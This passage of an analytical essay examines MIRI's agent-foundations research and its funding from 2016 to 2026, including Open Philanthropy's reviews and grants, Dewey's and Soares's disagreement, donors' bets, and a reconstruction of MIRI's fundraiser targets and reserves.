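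Soares took much of the blame for the failure to communicate with Dewey. Dewey had asked how an AI system would fail if its designers did not understand logical uncertainty, and Soares had tried to give examples. He now thought he should have explained at once that MIRI did not choose its problems that way. Halfway through the review, a summary by Dewey revealed many misunderstandings. Soares accepted that a cautious donor could reasonably wait for clearer successes.

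Bensinger and Soares gave good reasons to think that the review had underrated MIRI. But Lewis was right that donors had only MIRI's word that a longer conversation would have changed the reviewers' minds.

### The two disagreements behind the reviews

Soares traced most of his differences with the advisers to two questions: whether alignment needs a principled understanding of AI, and whether basic research can change which kind of AI comes first. One adviser's example of good safety research, double Q-learning, shows how their priorities differed. In the original Q-learning method, a system estimates the value of each available action and prefers the one with the highest estimate. That estimate is often highest because it has a large positive error, so the system becomes overconfident. Double Q-learning, a later method, reduces this overconfidence by using one set of estimates to choose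 the action and another to value it. The adviser wanted more work like this, which finds a specific fault in a real method and fixes it.

Soares agreed that such work was useful but expected other machine learning researchers to do it anyway. He wanted MIRI to help bring about a change as large as the move from expert systems, which follow rules written by people, to deep learning. Designers would be able to understand the new kind of AI's reasoning.

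MIRI's case for agent foundations depended on Soares being right on both points. Even if engineers do need a principled understanding, the research doesn't help if a small group of mathematicians has no influence over which kind of AI the engineers build. Soares and the advisers did agree that, without a special effort, designers probably would not understand the reasoning of the first smarter-than-human systems very well.

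### Dewey's estimate in 2017

Dewey returned to the question in a 2017 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. He thought there was roughly a 25% chance that agent foundations would apply to early advanced AI systems. He knew of no case of anyone using a complete mathematical description of ideal reasoning to design or fix a real AI system. Few AI researchers had become strong advocates of the work. Given both points, he put the chance that a mature version would significantly help people who did little other alignment research build aligned AI at about 20%.

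He then halved this to 10%, because he thought other research could do the same job. He was most hopeful about training systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. Such a system could copy human judgment imperfectly, as long as it understood people well enough to avoid disastrous actions and to ask when it was unsure.

Dewey saw a problem with treating other researchers' lack of interest as evidence against agent foundations. He believed that MIRI's decision theory was a significant advance in philosophy, although few professional philosophers had taken it up. But a few philosophers had studied the decision theory seriously and thought highly of it, while he knew of no similar group of AI researchers who supported agent foundations.

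Soares replied with an example from programming. In the early 1970s the designers of the C language chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length at the start. The decision seemed small, but it was still causing security faults decades later. He worried that similar early choices could make an AI system extremely hard to align. He did not think an AI system had to be free of bugs, and he expected most serious flaws to stop it from working or to be obvious. He was concerned that a team might see that its system was misaligned but be unable to fix it in a reasonable time.

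Dewey wanted some of this research to continue even if it had only a 10% chance of being useful, because few others would fund or do it. He thought MIRI was about the right size, and he was ambivalent about paying for it to grow.

### The later grants and Lewis's bets

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. The $1.25 million a year was two and a half times the 2016 grant and not far below the amount Open Philanthropy had earlier declined to give. Open Philanthropy decided sooner than planned, largely because of one very positive review of logical induction. The reviewer was a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation in the field and an interest in AI safety. Open Philanthropy had never before found anyone comparable who was so excited about MIRI's technical work.

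This partly filled the gap that Dewey had noticed. But it was only one opinion, and donors could not examine the reasoning because Open Philanthropy did not publish the review or name the reviewer. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical of the research on balance, given its advisers' views, but it now saw a much more robust case that the work had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". It was also less worried that a large grant would look like an endorsement, since it had by then funded several other groups in the field.

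Lewis lost a $1,000 bet because of the renewal. In 2016 he had bet Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review would not judge MIRI's research more favourably. He conceded, and Shulman sent the money to MIRI. *Bet Payoff 1 OpenPhil MIRI Grant Increase* describes a second bet, in which Lewis predicted that for two years Open Philanthropy would neither report more confidence in MIRI's impact nor increase its grant. He lost that one after four months. Lewis took the result as a sign that MIRI was doing better than he had supposed. But the bets were about Open Philanthropy's opinion, and the research could still turn out to be useless.

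In February 2019 Open Philanthropy made another grant to MIRI, which eventually totaled $2,652,500 over two years. A committee set the amount by combining its members' judgments, and Open Philanthropy wrote in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before. It offered no new assessment of the research, most of which MIRI had by then stopped publishing. In 2020 it granted another $7,703,750, bringing its four grants for general support to about $14.6 million. Open Philanthropy had become increasingly willing to fund MIRI, but its published case for the research had hardly changed since 2017.

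### The advisers' view of deep learning, ten years later

According to Open Philanthropy, the advisers had reached a strong consensus in 2016 that agent foundations was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy used "transformative" for AI that would change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. AI has not yet had an effect on that scale, but the 20 years run until 2036. The most capable systems of late 2026 use deep learning, and they write software, prove new theorems and carry out long tasks largely on their own. Deep learning therefore looks much more likely to produce transformative AI by 2036 than it did in 2016.

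One adviser also predicted, in the reviews that Open Philanthropy published, that developers would probably have to build systems "trained to reason well but whose reliability is ultimately an empirical question". The adviser thought this would probably make the theorem-prover research irrelevant. The quoted description fits current systems well, since their developers test them to find out how far to trust them. There is no public sign that logical induction or the theorem-prover work has helped anyone build or align a leading system. Dewey based much of his estimate on the possibility that advanced AI would look quite different from the machine learning of his day, and that has become less likely.

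The advisers were therefore probably right about how useful this research would be. Soares's hope of changing which kind of AI came first has also fared badly, but MIRI was very small, so its failure does not prove that a larger effort would have failed.

His other disagreement with the advisers is not settled. Developers now align their systems largely by training them on human examples and judgments, which is close to the approach Dewey preferred. These methods are imperfect but work well enough for widely used products. Nobody has shown that they will work on systems much smarter than the people supervising them. Soares never expected developers to wait for a principled theory, so the success of deep learning does not show that he was wrong about the danger of building AI without one.

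## Working out whether the money was needed

A charity can do good work and have no use for more money, so a donor who still wanted to support MIRI after reading the reviews also needed to check whether it could use the money. MIRI (2016) gave enough figures in the fundraiser post for a donor to check this with some arithmetic.

### The budget and the three targets

MIRI's budget was $950,000 in 2014, $1.65 million in 2015 and about $1.75 million in 2016. It had planned to spend $1.825 million in 2016 but took on fewer researchers than expected. For 2017 it estimated $2–2.2 million. Two more researchers had signed on to join the existing seven, and the eventual team of 13 to 17 would cost $3–4 million a year. Before it stopped growing, MIRI also wanted two years' runway, meaning enough reserves to keep spending for two years with no new income. It began the drive with about 14 months' runway.

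To hold two years of expenses in reserve at the larger size, MIRI would need $6–8 million, and it had roughly $2.5 million. The full plan required it to double its yearly income and roughly triple its reserves, so the 2016 drive could pay for only a first step.

At the basic target of $750,000, MIRI expected to carry out its growth plans with some caution. At $1 million it could take more chances in hiring, though its reserves might fall below a year's spending in 2017 if it hired more people than expected. At $1.25 million it could grow faster than Soares expected with no real risk of its reserves falling that low. Soares said money beyond $1.25 million probably wouldn't change the plans for 2017 much.

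MIRI did not publish the calculation behind these targets. The following is a reconstruction from the figures in the post:

1. Spending of $2.1 million a year, the middle of the estimate, is $175,000 a month. Fourteen months' runway is then about $2.45 million in reserve.
2. Soares expected four-fifths of donations to come from the drive and one-fifth from off-fundraiser donations, which are gifts from individuals outside the weeks of a drive. Each dollar raised in the drive should therefore go with another 25 cents later.
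3. He also expected $580,000 in grants. Open Philanthropy was likely to renew its $500,000, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that had funded AI safety research, owed a final $80,000.
4. After a year, the reserve is $2.45 million plus all of this income, minus $2.1 million.

| Raised in the drive | Off-fundraiser donations | Grants | Reserve after a year | Runway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
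| $750,000 | $187,500 | $580,000 | $1.87 million | 10.7 months |
| $1,000,000 | $250,000 | $580,000 | $2.18 million | 12.5 months |
| $1,250,000 | $312,500 | $580,000 | $2.49 million | 14.2 months |
| $750,000, with no renewal | $187,500 | $80,000 | $1.37 million | 7.8 months |

The results fit Soares's descriptions well. Meeting the middle target would leave MIRI with just over a year's runway, which a few extra hires could reduce to less than a year, and the top target adds a margin of about two months. He seems to have chosen the targets with a year's reserve in mind.

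The last row shows how much MIRI depended on Open Philanthropy. Without the renewal, MIRI would have had to raise $1.15 million in the drive to end the year with the same 10.7 months. With the $1.25 million a year that Open Philanthropy granted in 2017, even reaching just the basic target would have given MIRI about 15 months.

The reconstruction assumes flat spending, although MIRI was raising money to grow. If spending had reached $2.5 million a year by the end, the $1.87 million in the first row would have lasted only nine months. The reconstruction also assumes that Soares was right about donations outside fundraisers, which a donor had reason to doubt. In 2015 MIRI received $960,000 in its two drives and $467,000 from individuals at other times, so about a third of the total came outside the drives. With only one drive in 2016, that share was likely to rise.

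If both grants had arrived but nobody else had given anything, MIRI would still have had about five months' runway after a year. It was in no immediate danger of closing, and donors were paying for growth and a safer reserve.

### How the drive went

In the October version of the appeal, MIRI (2016) warned that a few regular donors were giving less than usual and that it might miss its basic target. With four days left, the drive had raised about $384,000. Soares told Gregory Lewis on the Effective Altruism Forum that this was perhaps 35–60% of what he would have expected based on past drives.

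Donors gave about $205,000 more in those four days, and the drive closed at about $589,000. MIRI reported a shortfall of about $160,000 in its *Post-fundraiser update* (2016) and asked donors to cover it by the end of the year. They had done so by 22 December.

The totals MIRI gave at different times differ by only about 1%. In November it counted $589,316 from 247 donors, in December $589,248 from 251 donors, and in its review of the year $595,947. MIRI said in the review that it often makes small corrections to its contributions data. The running total had also included employers' matching gifts and pledges to give later in the year, and some of these presumably arrived late or in different amounts.

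In the November update, MIRI was also more specific about what it would do with extra money. It wanted to try out several possible researchers for three months each but could not afford to try them all. Each additional $75,000 a year would probably let it try one more person over the next 18 months, up to a maximum of three to five. A three-month trial should cost much less than that, so MIRI presumably wanted to be able to keep anyone who did well. This was better evidence of need than anything in the September post, but it came after the drive had ended.

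### Why donors were slow

MIRI's best guess in November was that more donors than expected were waiting until the end of the year to give, but it could not rule out a real fall in support. In the exchange with Lewis, Soares also worried that donors might expect Open Philanthropy to take over MIRI's funding, or might read something MIRI had done as a signal to give less. Lewis suspected that Open Philanthropy's critical write-up had made enthusiastic donors less keen on MIRI or led them to give to other AI safety groups instead.

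MIRI's full-year accounts for 2016 fit its guess best. MIRI raised $2,285,200, up 44% from $1,584,109 in 2015. About $430,000 came in December, more than in December of either 2014 or 2015, when MIRI was running winter drives. It kept 89% of its 2015 funders' support, measured in dollars, compared with an average of 46% for American charities. The number of funders rose from 491 to 571.

December's gifts also show that the forecast for donations outside the fundraiser was much too low. In the reconstruction, a drive that reached $750,000 implied $937,500 from individuals over a full year. The drive and December together brought in about $1.02 million, so MIRI passed the level of support implied by its basic target, even though the drive missed that target.

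But the 44% increase overstates the growth in ordinary giving. Without Open Philanthropy's $500,000, the 2016 total is $1,785,200, which is 13% more than in 2015. Without Blake Borgeson's $300,000 as well, it is $1,485,200, or 6% less. The second comparison is unfavorable to 2016, because it excludes large gifts from that year but none from 2015. Together, the two figures suggest that support from everyone else was roughly flat. That support also depended on larger donors. Only 45% of the 2015 funders gave again, so those who did must have included most of the large ones.

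There is little sign that the grant reduced MIRI's other funding. According to Soares, Open Philanthropy had expected its $500,000 to raise MIRI's 2016 revenue from $1.6–2 million to $2.1–2.5 million. Actual revenue was $1.79 million without the grant and $2.29 million with it, each within the expected range. Without the grant, MIRI would have roughly covered its budget of $1.75 million, so in effect the grant went into its reserves.

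Lewis's explanation is harder to test. Some donors may have hesitated in October because of the write-up, then given in December for other reasons. In the accounts, they would look the same as people who always give in December. Public recommendations may also have won some of them back. Two came from Open Philanthropy's own staff, Daniel Dewey and Nick Beckstead, who included MIRI in a list of ten reasonably strong options for individual donors.

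### Two recommendations from that winter

MIRI also directed undecided donors to recommendations by Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Ben Hoskin, an investment analyst.

Cotton-Barratt, the donor who wanted the field to pursue several agendas at once, had never given to MIRI before. He argued that most of AI safety now had enough money but was short of capable people. MIRI, however, had been developing a supply of possible researchers and had just missed its funding target, so he thought extra money would probably lead to more work within a year. He guessed that, compared with other technical groups, this made MIRI 5 to 20 times more attractive as a place to send money than as a place to send people, but he was very unsure of the number.

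He also thought Open Philanthropy's comparison with an unsupervised graduate student was quite unfair, because much of the work in a new field is stating a problem precisely, after which the solution may be easy. He found some of MIRI's writing unclear. But he had once thought decision theory was mostly irrelevant to AI safety, and MIRI's staff had changed his mind after more than a year of failed explanations. This made him more willing to trust them on points he could not follow.

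Hoskin compared what several groups working on AI risk had produced in 2016 with what they had spent. He counted logical induction and one other MIRI paper among the year's five most valuable, and gave MIRI partial credit for a third. MIRI had spent about $1.75 million and the Future of Humanity Institute about $1.4 million. Hoskin was more confident that the institute's work would be useful than MIRI's, because advanced AI might come from just adding layers to neural networks, which could make MIRI's approach unworkable. But he thought almost nobody else would do MIRI's work if MIRI stopped. He recommended giving to both, with somewhat more going to MIRI.

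The new machine learning agenda made up half of the planned research. He doubted that it was a good idea, since it was outside MIRI's expertise and mainstream researchers could more easily take it up.

The two recommendations are useful partly because, unlike Open Philanthropy's review, they compare MIRI with other places to give. Hoskin noted that OpenAI reportedly had $1 billion in pledges and that Stuart Russell's new centre at Berkeley had more than $5 million, so neither had much need of small donors. But he mainly compared past output with total spending, and only Cotton-Barratt said much about what an extra dollar would do. Both had ties to MIRI, as Cotton-Barratt knew several of its staff personally and Hoskin had been an intern there before it changed its name.

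### Whether MIRI grew as planned

At first, MIRI grew more slowly than planned. As of its review of 2016, it still had seven research fellows and assistant fellows and expected to have ten within three or four months. It hired two more researchers in early 2017, but Taylor and LaVictoire left, which cancelled out the gain. After that, its budget grew much faster than Soares had predicted.

| Year | Spending | Research staff |
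|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $950,000 (budget) | 3 |
| 2015 | $1.65 million | 6 |
| 2016 | $1.75 million | 7 |
| 2017 | $2.1–2.5 million (planned) | Two hired, at least two left |
| 2018 | About $3.5 million | Two more than at the 2017 drive |
| 2019 | About $6 million | Twice as many as two years earlier |
| 2020 | $7.7 million | The largest team MIRI has had |

MIRI (2018) reported that donors had given significantly more than it expected and that it had found more ways to use the money well. As a result, it spent in 2018 what it had planned to spend in 2019. This suggests that Soares's upper limit of $1.25 million was a fair guide to one year's plans, but not to how much MIRI could use once it had time to recruit.

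MIRI probably met its goal of 13 to 17 researchers in 2019. MIRI (2019) told donors that it had doubled its research team in two years. During the same drive, MIRI (2019) planned to keep growing at a similar rate, adding about ten research staff by the end of 2021. This implies a research team of about ten in late 2017 and about 20 in late 2019, when MIRI had about 30 employees in total. The estimate of 20 may include software engineers, whom MIRI did not begin hiring until 2017.

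MIRI kept growing past that size, although Soares had thought it would stop there, provided it had a two-year runway. In 2019, MIRI described reserves of 15 to 18 months as exactly where it wanted to be. The larger team cost about $6 million a year, compared with his estimate of $3–4 million. Donors who had hoped to help MIRI reach a stable size were supporting a longer expansion, much of it devoted to the unpublished research that MIRI later said had mostly failed.

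MIRI had held a single autumn drive to spend less time on fundraising, but the shortfall meant that staff had to raise money again at the end of the year. In *2017 Updates and Strategy*, MIRI said there was a good chance it would go back to two drives. It apparently kept to one but moved it to the season when its donors preferred to give. Its "annual fundraiser" ran through December and passed its highest target (MIRI 2017).

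Thanks to support received in 2020 and 2021, MIRI held no fundraiser between 2019 and 2025. That support included a 2020 grant from Open Philanthropy, which MIRI's *April 2020 Newsletter* (2020) described as its largest so far. MIRI had planned a fundraiser for 2024 but dropped the idea when it found that it had just over two years of reserves (MIRI, 2024). This is some evidence that MIRI asks for money when its own figures show a need.

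MIRI's finances in 2025 resembled those of 2016 on a larger scale, although the money now went mainly to public communication and policy work. MIRI (2025) expected to spend about $7.1 million that year and finish it with $10 million in reserve. At the next year's budget of about $8 million, that reserve would last 15 months, one month longer than in 2016. MIRI wanted enough for two years, or $16 million, so it set out to raise $6 million.

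MIRI missed its target in the 2025 fundraiser and donors gave late, as in 2016. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) put the total at $3.4 million. Around 350 donors gave $1.8 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on humanity's long-term survival, matched $1.6 million. About 71% of the direct gifts arrived on or after 25 December. On 31 December donors gave $582,427, almost as much as MIRI had raised in the whole 2016 drive.

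In early 2026, MIRI then received $2.9 million from an anonymous donor and $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the main funder of Open Philanthropy. MIRI said its reserves had roughly tripled. Adding the new money to the $10 million it expected to have gives about $26 million, or more than three years' spending at $8 million a year. So an individual donor had a much weaker reason to think MIRI needed the money in 2026 than in 2016, unless it expanded well beyond that budget.
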